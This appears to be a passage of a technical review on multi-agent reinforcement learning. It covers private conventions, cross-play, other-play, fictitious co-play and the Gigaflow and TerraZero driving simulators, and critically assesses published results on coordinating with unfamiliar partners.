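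### Turn signals in simulated traffic

Few experiments have studied learned signals in driving. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of how automated vehicles share information, calls the evidence limited because learned signals are unstable, hard to interpret and hard to audit for safety.

One of these experiments comes from Pal and colleagues, whose simulated cars sorted themselves into a fast lane on the right. In most of their tests, the cars could communicate only through motion. For one test at an intersection, the researchers added a channel, modeled on a turn signal, that let each car send a single bit, 0 or 1, to the car behind. The bit came to correlate with the sender's heading, and the correlation grew stronger as the researchers made the cars' distance sensors less reliable. This fits the theory, since a signal is more useful when a driver can see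 less. However, Pal and colleagues did not report whether the cars behind reacted to the bit.

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020) studied a harder situation, a "zipper" merge in which many cars on the left want to move right while most of those on the right want to move left. Tang traced the road from a satellite image and put up to about ten other cars on it. The learning car controlled its steering, acceleration and turn signal, and could see the turn signals of its eight nearest neighbours. It gained 100 points for reaching its destination and lost 500 for a collision. It also lost 0.1 whenever its signal was on, to discourage it from leaving the signal on all the time.

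Training had three stages. In the first, all the other cars followed hand-written rules: they kept their distance with a version of the IDM, changed lanes when they found a large enough gap, and used their turn signals. In the second, 30% of the cars followed these rules, 30% ran the policy from the first stage, and 40% ran the policy still in training. The third stage added policies from the second, leaving 10% rule-based cars. Tang then tested each driver in 250 trials, with these success rates:

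| Driver tested | All others rule-based | Half rule-based, half stage 1 | Final training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based car | 62.8% | – | – |
| Policy after stage 1 | 94.8% | 77.2% | – |
| Policy after stage 2 | 96.0% | 91.2% | – |
| Policy after stage 3 | 93.2% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Tang summarises the result as an improvement from 63% to over 98%, but the two figures are for different drivers in different traffic, and most of the improvement came before self-play began. The first-stage policy, trained without copies of itself, already succeeded in 94.8% of trials among rule-based cars. When copies of it replaced half of those cars, its success rate fell to 77.2%. Self-play largely fixed this weakness but brought no clear gain in traffic made up only of rule-based cars.

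The final policy did best in traffic where 90% of the cars ran learned policies from its own training. This could be because the policies shared habits, or because the rule-based cars drove badly. Tang found that the rule-based cars were at fault in most of their collisions with cars running learned policies.

The rule-based cars used turn signals because Tang had programmed them to. The only evidence that the learned policy used them is a single sequence of images, in which the car switches on its signal, waits for the car beside it to accelerate, and then merges. The small penalty for signaling strengthens this evidence slightly, since a policy that had no use for the signal should have learned to leave it off. Tang did not count how often this happened, or hide the signals from the other cars to see whether they would drive differently. The learned cars had also trained among rule-based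 cars that used their signals in a fixed way, so any code they learned may have been less private than one from pure self-play.

### Cross-play as a test for private codes

A private code is hard to spot by watching a policy drive, because a signal may look like an ordinary movement. Cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs, can reveal a mismatch even when nobody knows what the signals are. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual calculation for two players. Let J(i, j) be the average score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The self-play score is the average of J(i, i) over all runs, and the cross-play score is the average of J(i, j) over all pairs of different runs. The gap shows how much the policies depend on habits from their own run. In the signalling game with four intentions, the self-play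 score would be 1 and the expected cross-play score 0.25.

Much of the evidence on this gap comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from one to five, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The game ends if players make three wrong plays.

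A hint can mean more than it literally says. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a card-game player hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. Renaming the colours doesn't change the game, and five colours can swap names in 5! = 120 ways, so a code that gives every colour its own meaning has 120 equally good versions.

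Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents with a strong self-play method called SAD, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents scored 23.97 on average when playing with copies of themselves, close to the maximum, but only 2.52 when playing with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner read the same hint as "play your second card". A few misunderstandings like this are enough to end a game.

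The drop was much smaller, from 24.09 to 17.65, when the agents also had to predict during training whether each of their cards was playable. Hu and colleagues think this encouraged them to rely on the literal meaning of hints. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) finds that ordinary training settings, particularly the size of the bonus for acting unpredictably, can also greatly change cross-play scores. Self-play therefore does not always produce codes as private as those of the 12 SAD agents.

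A good cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent can work with people, because separate training runs can evidently share habits that people do not have. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents from other seeds. It averaged 9.15 with the volunteers, and 85% of those games ended early because of wrongly played cards. The volunteers' lack of expertise explains only part of this result, since they averaged 15.75 with an agent from other-play, a method designed for unfamiliar partners.

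Language models, which learn from human text, may have less trouble with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 at Hanabi and o4-mini averaged 11.3 when each played with copies of itself. Teams that mixed the two tended to score in between, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Both models may have learned the same human way of giving hints.

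Cars from different companies will differ in more than their random seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters with 11 versions of an other-play training program for Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so pairing seeds was a fair substitute for pairing separately written programs. However, they tested only one game and one training method, and other-play already discourages arbitrary codes.

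In driving, Wang and colleagues found no gap between self-play and cross-play scores for their policies, which had all started by imitating human drivers. But the success rate fell when they tested these policies among replayed human drivers. They attribute the fall to lost conventions, since a merge that relies on the other car to make room can fail when that car does not respond. Replayed cars never respond to other cars, though, so the fall could come from that alone rather than from a difference in conventions.

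## Training for unknown partners without human data

An agent can train for unknown partners without recordings of people. Other-play keeps it from relying on conventions that a stranger could not guess. Fictitious co-play trains it with so many different partners that it has to learn to adjust to them. Researchers developed both methods on cooperative games, and both need changes before they can be used for driving.

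### A partner with scrambled labels

Hu and colleagues, whose Hanabi agents misread each other's hints, designed other-play to address this problem. Other-play uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ relabels the states, observations and actions without changing the rewards or how the game unfolds. Swapping the names of two colours in Hanabi is one example. For a policy π, φ(π) is the policy that plays the same way under the new labels, so it might hint "red" where π would hint "blue".

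Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² with the highest average score together, J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where each game draws φ at random from the set of known symmetries. In practice, the programmer shuffles the labels separately for each player before every game and leaves the rest of the training as it was. The agent still plays with a copy of itself. But a code in which "blue" has a meaning of its own no longer helps, because the copy may see the same hint as "red".

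Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A policy trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy. Policies from two separate runs match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11.

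In other-play, the nine levers are interchangeable, but no relabelling can turn the tenth into one of them, because its reward is different. If the policy chooses the tenth lever with probability p, its average score is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is highest at p = 1, where both players choose the odd lever and get 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents did this with both their training partners and strangers. Self-play agents trained to maximise their own score would never choose this lever.

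They also proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the designers share no labels for the levers. People often share labels. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York can guess where to meet because both know the city.

Hu and colleagues applied other-play to Hanabi, using the permutations of the five colours as symmetries. Adding it to their basic training method raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged, at 23.93. When the agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. But some private conventions survived. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and permuting the colours does not affect this convention because the hint means the same thing whatever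 its colour.

The 20 board game players also scored higher on average with an other-play agent than with a self-play agent. Because some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. Removing arbitrary codes made it a better partner for these people but not a reliable one, since it still lost 45% of its games early.

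Someone also has to specify the symmetries for the algorithm. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a benchmark built on a cooperative cooking game, calls this a limitation because the symmetries there depend on each kitchen's layout. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a way to learn relabellings from play by looking for those that leave a policy's average score unchanged. These relabellings form a larger set than the game's exact symmetries, and using them improved coordination between separately trained agents. Street networks rarely have exact symmetries, so this kind of method would probably suit them better than a hand-written list.

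### Why symmetry cannot choose a side of the road

Choosing a side of the road is like a lever game without the odd lever, because neither option stands out. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* describes a simple traffic game in which ten cars move around a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reach and losing 5 for hitting another car. Across 20 self-play runs, the cars developed two incompatible conventions, driving on the left in some runs and on the right in others.

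If the whole game is reflected in a mirror, every car that kept left now keeps right and the rewards stay the same, so the reflection is a symmetry. Other-play reflects the partner in half the games. For example, two oncoming cars might each get 1 for passing safely and −10 for a head-on crash. Whichever side the policy keeps to, its partner keeps to the same side in half the games, and they pass safely. In the other half, the partner keeps to the opposite side and they crash, so the policy averages −4.5. Stopping whenever another car approaches scores higher than keeping to either side.

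The unmarked crossing described earlier has the same problem, because its two rules are mirror images of each other. The best possible other-play score there is 0.076, compared with 0.95 for two drivers who share a rule. Other-play would therefore train a driver that nearly always waits.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) argues that players who cannot tell several options apart should choose each with the same probability. It adds that this does little harm if the game repeats. After a mismatch, each player can repeat its own last choice or copy the other's, with equal probability. They then have a 50% chance of matching in the next round, and once they match, they keep that choice. Two pedestrians who meet in a corridor can coordinate this way, but two cars at speed may collide head-on the first time they mismatch.

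A map with lane directions solves the problem of which side of the road to drive on. Reflecting the map also reflects its arrows, so "keep right" becomes "keep left", and both follow from the rule "go with the arrows". This is how the policy that Wang and colleagues first trained on Boston driving could learn to keep left from maps of Singapore alone. Similarly, a priority sign distinguishes two cars at a crossing, provided that the policy can observe the sign and something in training leads the policy to act on it.

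Other-play cannot recover the rule human drivers follow if neither the map nor the reward favours it over the alternatives. It may even prepare a policy poorly for drivers who follow such a rule. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that methods built to avoid specialised conventions fail to coordinate with partners who use them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting agents use what they are both attending to during the game as an extra cue, which can help even when there is no symmetry to exploit.

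### Cooking with strangers

Most studies of cooperation with people use Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified two-player version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The players cook three onions in a pot, serve the soup in a dish, and both get the same reward. One of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow loop around a counter. The players can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they go in opposite directions.

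Carroll and colleagues paired each of 60 people with one of three kinds of agent. The first had trained by self-play, the second in a population of agents that learned together, and the third with a model of human play. The researchers had fitted this model to about half of the 12 to 17 games they recorded in each kitchen. Teams with the third kind of agent scored significantly higher overall. They were ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

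In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually stuck to one direction of travel and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's route when the agent was carrying onions. The differences were smaller than in tests with simulated humans, probably because real people learned their partner's habits during the game, which a driver who meets a car once at a junction can't do.

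Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same adaptability from artificial partners alone. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 agents in separate self-play runs and keeps three versions of each: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. It then freezes all 96 and trains a new agent to earn the highest average reward with a partner drawn at random from them. Since the partners no longer learn, the new agent must do all the adapting. Its memory lets it use the first part of a game to work out what kind of partner it has.

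The separate runs supply different conventions and the earlier versions supply different levels of skill. Strouse and colleagues checked how much the second part matters by training another agent with only the 32 finished partners. The average numbers of soups delivered per game were:

| Partner in the test | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained with finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
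| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both agents had practiced with the same 32 fully trained partners, so the difference comes from practice with less skilled ones. More training runs helped up to a point. Deliveries with the human model rose from 8.4 with four runs to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to every alternative. Their preference was narrow when the alternative was an agent trained with a model of human play. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person moved. The human model was built from half the data of only 25 recorded games, so a better model might have reversed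 the result.

### New kitchens and unusual tastes

Later studies have revised this picture in two ways. Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether training in many different kitchens would force an agent to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained an agent by plain self-play, without a population, and then had 80 people play with it in two difficult kitchens it had not seen before, one of them Coordination Ring.

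The agent trained in constantly changing kitchens scored significantly higher than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in the test kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner act partly at random, but people rated it the better partner and bumped into it least. An agent that trains in a single kitchen can memorise a sequence such as "go to the third square and pick up", and its copy can rely on that, but the sequence is useless when the kitchen changes every time. The fictitious co-play agent scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

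Driving policies already train on thousands of different street scenes, so they may get this benefit without any special method. This might partly explain why *Nocturne* found no sign of incompatible conventions between separate runs, although its policies drove too poorly to support a firm conclusion.

However, training in varied environments still leaves agents with equally good options to choose between. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a small foraging game in which both players must go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play across many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a population of partners. This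 second agent, which also had to predict the game's next state, got the highest scores in an Overcooked study with 73 people. It also inferred something about its partner's skill, and in at least one situation it chose a different pot with a beginner than with an expert.

The other revision addresses the kinds of partner missing from a training population. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions trying to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent adds onions anyway, producing a mixed soup that is worth nothing. Every partner it trained with had maximised the same reward, so none had different preferences. Training partners from more random seeds would add more ways to earn that reward, but would not produce a partner with a preference against onions.

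People also differ from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a study of 25 people in Coordination Ring and finds that they followed several conventions. Its method, CoMeDi, deliberately seeks out varied partners, and was the only one tested that scored better with these people than an expert human partner did. *PopGen* (2026) also widens the population, but its partners are computer programs instead of trained networks. A programmer could, for example, write one that never touches onions. The agent practises most with the partners it handles worst.

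### A population of drivers

At the unmarked crossing, a population of self-play runs would contain about as many drivers who follow the left rule as drivers who follow the right rule. If the policy cannot tell them apart, its best response is again to wait, whichever side the other car comes from. This avoids crashes, but in a town where everyone gives way to the right, both cars stand still whenever the policy's car comes from the right.

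The policy could do better if it had time to learn which rule the other driver follows. In Overcooked, a policy has a minute with the same partner, but an encounter at a crossing lasts a few seconds. The lever game allows no time, and there a best response to fully trained self-play agents does no better than 0.11, since none of them chooses the odd lever. Hu and colleagues had tried training a population for Hanabi, but its cross-play scores were not high, and in hindsight they thought they should have expected this from the lever game. A driving policy could learn the local rule from earlier encounters, but several of the policies described so far have no memory.

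More seriously, the population may contain no driver who behaves like a person. Every run in Tartu would use the same reward, which includes nothing about stop lines, so 32 runs might learn 32 ways of deciding who goes first without any of them learning to treat the line as drivers are supposed to. Earlier checkpoints would add drivers who swerve and stall, which is good practice for avoiding crashes. But they probably would not resemble human beginners, who usually know basic rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, before they can park.

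*TerraZero* (2026), a driving simulator for self-play, replaces the frozen checkpoints with a mixture of other road users. The learning policy drives among cars that follow the IDM, cars run by a rule-based planner, jaywalking pedestrians, crashed vehicles and construction zones, so it can't rely on everyone else reacting as it would. But these road users follow rules written by programmers, so they resemble humans only to the extent that the rules capture human behavior.

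### A teacher that looks for solvable crashes

As the copies in self-play learn to cooperate, near-misses become rare and the traffic gives them little left to learn from. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, address this by training two policies with different aims. A teacher controls some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars crash. To stop it from simply ramming them, the researchers also run the same scene with the teacher driving every car. The teacher's objective is

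(student's crashes) − (crashes when the teacher drives every car) + β · (realism).

If the teacher cuts in so sharply that no driver could avoid it, the crash happens in both runs and the teacher gains nothing. It gains from a cut-in that it could have braked for and the student could not. The student has to avoid crashes and drive realistically, which means staying close to recorded human trajectories. β sets how much realism counts. The teacher could still inflate its gain by driving the attacking cars gently in the run where it controls every car, so those cars repeat their movements from one run in the other.

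Zhang, Biswas and colleagues tested the student on recorded highway and city traffic and on more than 100 hand-designed highway emergencies. The collision rates were:

| Training method | Highway emergencies | Recorded highway traffic | Recorded city traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 40.4% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.7% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Artificially worsened recordings | 12.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
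| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The ordinary self-play policy was weak by later standards. A self-play policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained in 2025 had a collision rate of 0.44%, although it was tested on different scenes and drove among copies of itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training with a teacher works better than self-play at full scale.

When the teacher's objective did not require scenes to be solvable, the student crashed in only 2.1% of the emergencies, but it made needless evasive manoeuvres in ordinary highway traffic and crashed in 1.8% of those scenes. When the objective did not require scenes to be realistic, the student crashed in 18.6% of the emergencies, because it had practised for situations too extreme to resemble them.

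A teacher of this kind should be good at finding private conventions. If the student expects cars from the right to wait, a teacher's car that comes from the right without waiting will cause a crash that a more careful driver could have avoided. The student then learns not to depend on the convention. This makes it more cautious, but only the realism term in the objective favours the human rule over the opposite rule, and that term needs recordings of human drivers.

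## Varied and erratic training partners: the Gigaflow approach

A driving policy can also learn not to trust a convention if some of its training partners break it at random. Gigaflow, Apple's simulator, trains its policy this way, without a teacher or human data. The method works better when a broken convention leads to a crash, because a few unreliable partners are then enough to make relying on it a mistake. If the result is only a delay, the policy may still learn to rely on the convention.

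### When it pays to slow down

Suppose that a policy approaches a crossing where its copies have the habit of giving way to it. It can enter at speed, or it can slow down and check. The payoffs below are invented:

| | Other car yields | Other car does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at speed | 1 | −10 |
| Slow down and check | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Let f be the share of other cars that fail to yield. Entering at speed earns an average reward of 1 − 11f, so slowing down is better once f exceeds 0.1/11, which is one car in 110, or about 0.9%. More generally, if reaching the goal earns a reward of G, crashing carries a penalty of c and slowing down carries a penalty of d, the threshold is d/(G + c). It falls when the penalty for crashing is larger or the penalty for slowing down is smaller.

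In ordinary self-play, f drops to almost zero as the copies learn the convention, so they have no reason to stay careful. If slightly more than 0.9% of partners are unreliable, the policy learns to slow down. This also protects it in a town that follows the opposite rule, even if the designer doesn't know the local rule. No one there yields to it, so entering at speed would earn −10 every time, while slowing down still earns 0.9.

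This protection becomes a disadvantage when other drivers are reliable. If only one human in 1,000 fails to yield, entering at speed earns an average of 0.989, so a policy that learned among worse drivers loses almost 0.09 per crossing. It may also surprise the drivers behind, who expect a car with priority to go.

A policy can do better than always slowing down if it watches whether the other car is braking. It can even use a private signal as a hint, as long as it can still stop if it has misread the signal. Training with unreliable partners mainly discourages the policy from trusting a signal when it would be too late to stop.

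### Two careful drivers still need a rule

Slowing down doesn't settle who goes first. Suppose that both cars have slowed to walking pace. If both go, they can brake in time, but they lose time and have to start again. The payoffs to one of them might be:

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.8 | 0.7 |

"The car from the left goes first" and "the car from the right goes first" are again both equilibria. Let f now be the share of other cars that break the rule. A car that is supposed to wait earns 0.8 − 0.1f by waiting and 0.7 + 0.2f by going, so it should follow the rule until f reaches a third. A car that is supposed to go should follow it until f reaches two thirds. Following a rule at walking pace can therefore remain the better choice with over 30 times as many unreliable partners as the habit of entering at speed can tolerate.

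In a town with the opposite rule, both cars would go or both would wait, and the policy would earn 0.7 instead of an average of 0.85. This loss is much smaller than the loss from a crash. But if both cars keep following their own rules, the same mismatch will happen at the next attempt, and they may get stuck.

The Tartu policy behaved in much the same way. It avoided its copies in the staged encounters but got stuck in standoffs with CARLA's cars. Sisask and colleagues were trying to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, but their policy did not perform as well as Gigaflow's.

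### A trillion steps of traffic

Each Gigaflow world contains up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to lorries. One small policy network, with about three million parameters, controls all of them. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. A full training run covers a trillion transitions, or 1.6 billion kilometres and 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the run.

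Most of this driving is uneventful. As the cars improve, the critic predicts their returns more accurately, and PPO learns almost nothing from routine driving such as going straight ahead. Gigaflow therefore discards every transition whose advantage is less than 1% of a running estimate of the largest advantage. This removes about 80% of the data and makes training 2.3 times as fast. In a shorter comparison run without the filter, the cars failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time. The filter also concentrates learning on unexpected events, such as a partner braking for no visible reason.

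The cars drive on eight synthetic CARLA maps with a total of 136 kilometres of road. Gigaflow stretches, skews and mirrors these maps to make 128 versions. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy has to learn to follow the lane directions rather than always keep right.

Gigaflow also gives each traffic light random durations, removes a fifth of the individual lights and a fifth of the groups that serve an intersection, and switches off all lights in a fifth of episodes. The cars therefore often have to decide which goes first without a signal.

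### Drivers with hidden motives

All the road users run the same network, so Gigaflow uses reward conditioning to make them behave differently. Each agent gets its own randomly drawn reward weights and observes them, which lets one policy drive in many styles. For example, one agent may lose 3 points for a collision plus an amount that depends on its speed, while another loses only the speed-related amount. The penalty for running a red light ranges from 0 to 1. Gigaflow also varies the agents' size, top speed and acceleration.

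An agent can't see any other agent's reward weights or destination. If an agent approaching a red light has a low penalty for running it, agents on the crossing road can't detect this until it fails to brake. A few agents get so little reward for following the lane direction that they may drive against traffic. After training, the designer can make the tested car drive carefully by choosing its reward weights, without changing the network.

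Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined which weights affect driving the most. They drew 200 random sets of weights, had the policy drive with each set in several nuPlan scenes, and grouped the resulting trajectories. The preferred position within the lane explained most of the variation, followed by how close a car had to get to its goal. The collision penalty was not among the six most informative settings. The drivers in these scenes seem to have differed more in where they drove than in how much risk they took, though scenes with more conflicts between cars might have given a different ranking.

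Unlike the partners in fictitious co-play, Gigaflow's careful and reckless drivers train together and share one network, so they may learn the same rule for who goes first even though they have different reasons to obey it. A reckless driver might break that rule, but it has no particular reason to follow the opposite one.

### Drivers who don't look

Gigaflow also makes some agents drive badly regardless of their rewards. Up to 5% occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, like a driver looking at a phone. Up to 10% brake sharply at random moments and then resume normal driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues want a defensive driver that can stay safe without other people's cooperation. Ideally, it would avoid both collisions and uncomfortable swerves even when another car makes a clearly erratic manoeuvre.

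Between lapses, the affected agents drive like any other copy because nothing in their input marks them as affected. Their earlier driving therefore gives no warning of a lapse. Gigaflow leaves their trajectories out of the data used to update the network, so the network learns to cope with inattentive drivers without learning to imitate them.

Whether a few blind drivers are enough to make the others careful depends on the threshold d/(G + c). If blind agents make up 5% of traffic and each is blind a tenth of the time, 0.5% of cars are blind at any moment. This is below the 0.9% in the earlier example, but delays reduce the reward much less in Gigaflow. Its discount factor is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds, so slowing down for three seconds reduces the value of a goal by only 1%. The penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is between 1 and 4 points, depending on the driver's weights.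 For a goal worth about 1 point, the threshold is then between 0.2% and 0.5%. A small bonus for keeping moving raises the threshold somewhat, but slowing down should still be worthwhile for the more careful drivers.

A policy that discounts future rewards more heavily would need a much larger share of unreliable partners to learn caution. With the discount factor that Cornelisse and colleagues used in 2026, 0.99 for each tenth of a second, a three-second delay reduces a goal's value by 26%. If the goal is four seconds away and a crash carries a 1-point penalty, slowing down is worthwhile only when more than about 10% of other cars fail to yield. The same share of blind drivers could therefore make one policy cautious and have almost no effect on another that discounts more heavily.

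Blind drivers teach the policy that another car may not yield, but not which car people expect to go first, because a car that cannot see others ignores both the left rule and the right rule.

Some evidence suggests that Gigaflow's policy responds to what other cars are doing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it in scenes with a scripted car that either kept a constant speed or behaved in some other scripted way. In a left turn across the scripted car's path, the policy went if that car yielded and waited if it did not. It also changed lanes to avoid a car cutting in and overtook one that stopped unexpectedly. The scripted car was not controlled by a copy of the policy, so the policy could not have relied on shared conventions. But these were selected demonstrations, and the researchers did not report how often the policy reacted correctly across a large set of similar scenes.

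### Strangers and copies in the tests

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. The other road users differed from test to test:

| Test | Who controlled the other cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier result compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | CARLA's rule-based drivers | 93 out of 100 | 90 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | CARLA's rule-based drivers | 92 out of 100 | 83 |
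| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | IDM, following lane centres | 93.8 out of 100 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, following recorded human paths | 0.43% collisions | 4.6% collisions |
| Long-distance test | Copies of the policy | Over 3 million km between incidents | – |

The first four rows do involve unfamiliar partners. Gigaflow's policy had never trained with CARLA's drivers or with the IDM, and it had to drive on real street layouts in nuPlan and Waymax after practising only on synthetic ones. Most of its earlier competitors had trained on data from the benchmark or been designed for it. These results are good evidence that the policy's skills do not depend on having copies of itself nearby.

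However, none of the unfamiliar drivers was a person. In Waymax, only the other cars' paths came from human driving, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their policy as driving "amidst recorded human drivers". The IDM controlled the cars' speed, and it brakes for a car ahead regardless of who has priority. It cannot misread signals because it does not use them. A policy with odd conventions could therefore do well in this traffic if it avoids collisions and keeps moving.

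The researchers watched every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine resulted from sensor errors or from scenes that started in an impossible state, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four others, a pedestrian replaying a recorded path walked into the car while the car was stopped or trying to get out of the way. The last two happened after other road users disobeyed traffic lights.

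In Waymax, there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 104 to IDM cars doing things the policy could not avoid, such as swerving straight into the tested car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision under way. They judged the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault. In one type of case, an IDM car came up fast from behind while the policy tried to avoid being hit.

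The policy had only five avoidable collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, but each scene lasts eight seconds. The scenes total 98 hours of driving, so the policy had one such collision about every 20 hours. Vinitsky estimates that human drivers go at least 20,000 miles between crashes, which would take more than 600 hours at 30 miles per hour. The comparison is rough because the scenes include merges, unprotected turns and faulty data, but it shows that the Waymax result does not establish human-level safety. The team that built the policy also decided which collisions were the policy's fault, although it published videos of them so that others can check.

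In CARLA, a third of all infractions were gridlocks, which the researchers attribute to CARLA's own traffic. Another 20% involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to anyone. The gridlocks fit the earlier argument, since a defensive driver can avoid a crash without being able to settle who moves first. But we can't tell how many were failures to coordinate without knowing how each one arose.

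In the long-distance test, 50 copies of the policy drove together, so none met an unfamiliar partner. All had the reward weights of careful drivers, including the highest collision penalty used in training. The researchers also removed random disturbances from the cars' movements, restored CARLA's normal traffic lights, made each car treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were, and let it decide 15 times per second instead of about three. Under these conditions, a car drove for 17.5 years on average before it hit something or left the road.

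Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The policy's figure is more than three times as high, but human drivers share the road with strangers, some of them distracted or drunk. Fifty copies of the policy all drive carefully, and they can benefit from any convention that only they have learned. Their long run without an incident shows that the policy can control a car very precisely, but it doesn't show how well the policy drives with people.

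### TerraZero's scripted partners

In July 2026, the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition published *TerraZero*, a successor to Gigaflow. *TerraZero* keeps the random reward weights and uses similar rewards, but adds maps of real cities from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets to those from CARLA. It also trains its policy alongside the scripted road users described earlier, because a policy that trains only with copies of itself could settle into what *TerraZero* calls "degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria".

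These scripted drivers can stay different from the copies because they never learn the copies' habits, whereas a blind Gigaflow car returns to those habits once it can see again. Some scripted drivers run the IDM in a normal, assertive or cautious mode, and may switch modes during an episode. Others run a planner that simulates several possible paths and picks the one with the best score for progress, comfort and safety. TerraZero also hides the destination from 30% of the learning vehicles, which then have to drive sensibly without it.

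On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, TerraZero scored 94.19 and Gigaflow scored 93.8. TerraZero was better at avoiding at-fault collisions (99.0 against 98.4) and slightly worse on progress. The overall difference is small, and TerraZero's tested policy had the advantage of training on nuPlan maps and among cars that follow the IDM, which also controls the other cars in the test. Those cars were therefore much more familiar to TerraZero than to Gigaflow.

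*TerraZero* also shows how little this score has to do with human driving. When the benchmark moved the tested car along the path its human driver had taken, the car scored only 82.05. It lost points mainly through collisions, probably because the IDM cars did not behave like the people that driver had been responding to. A policy that scores 94 handles IDM traffic better than a recording of a human does, but it is not necessarily a better partner for human drivers.

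*TerraZero* also reports results on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds situations such as roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic to nuPlan scenes. These situations require more interaction, although the other cars still follow simple reactive rules. TerraZero scored 70.87 on the official set of 80 scenes, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which was rule-based.

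On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, TerraZero scored 71.31 overall. It scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. This pattern, like the gridlocks in CARLA, is what one would expect from a policy that has learned to avoid crashes with unreliable drivers but not how to get them to let it through. The low progress score could also have simpler causes, such as difficulty finding a way around roadworks.

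### SHRED's pedestrians and cyclists

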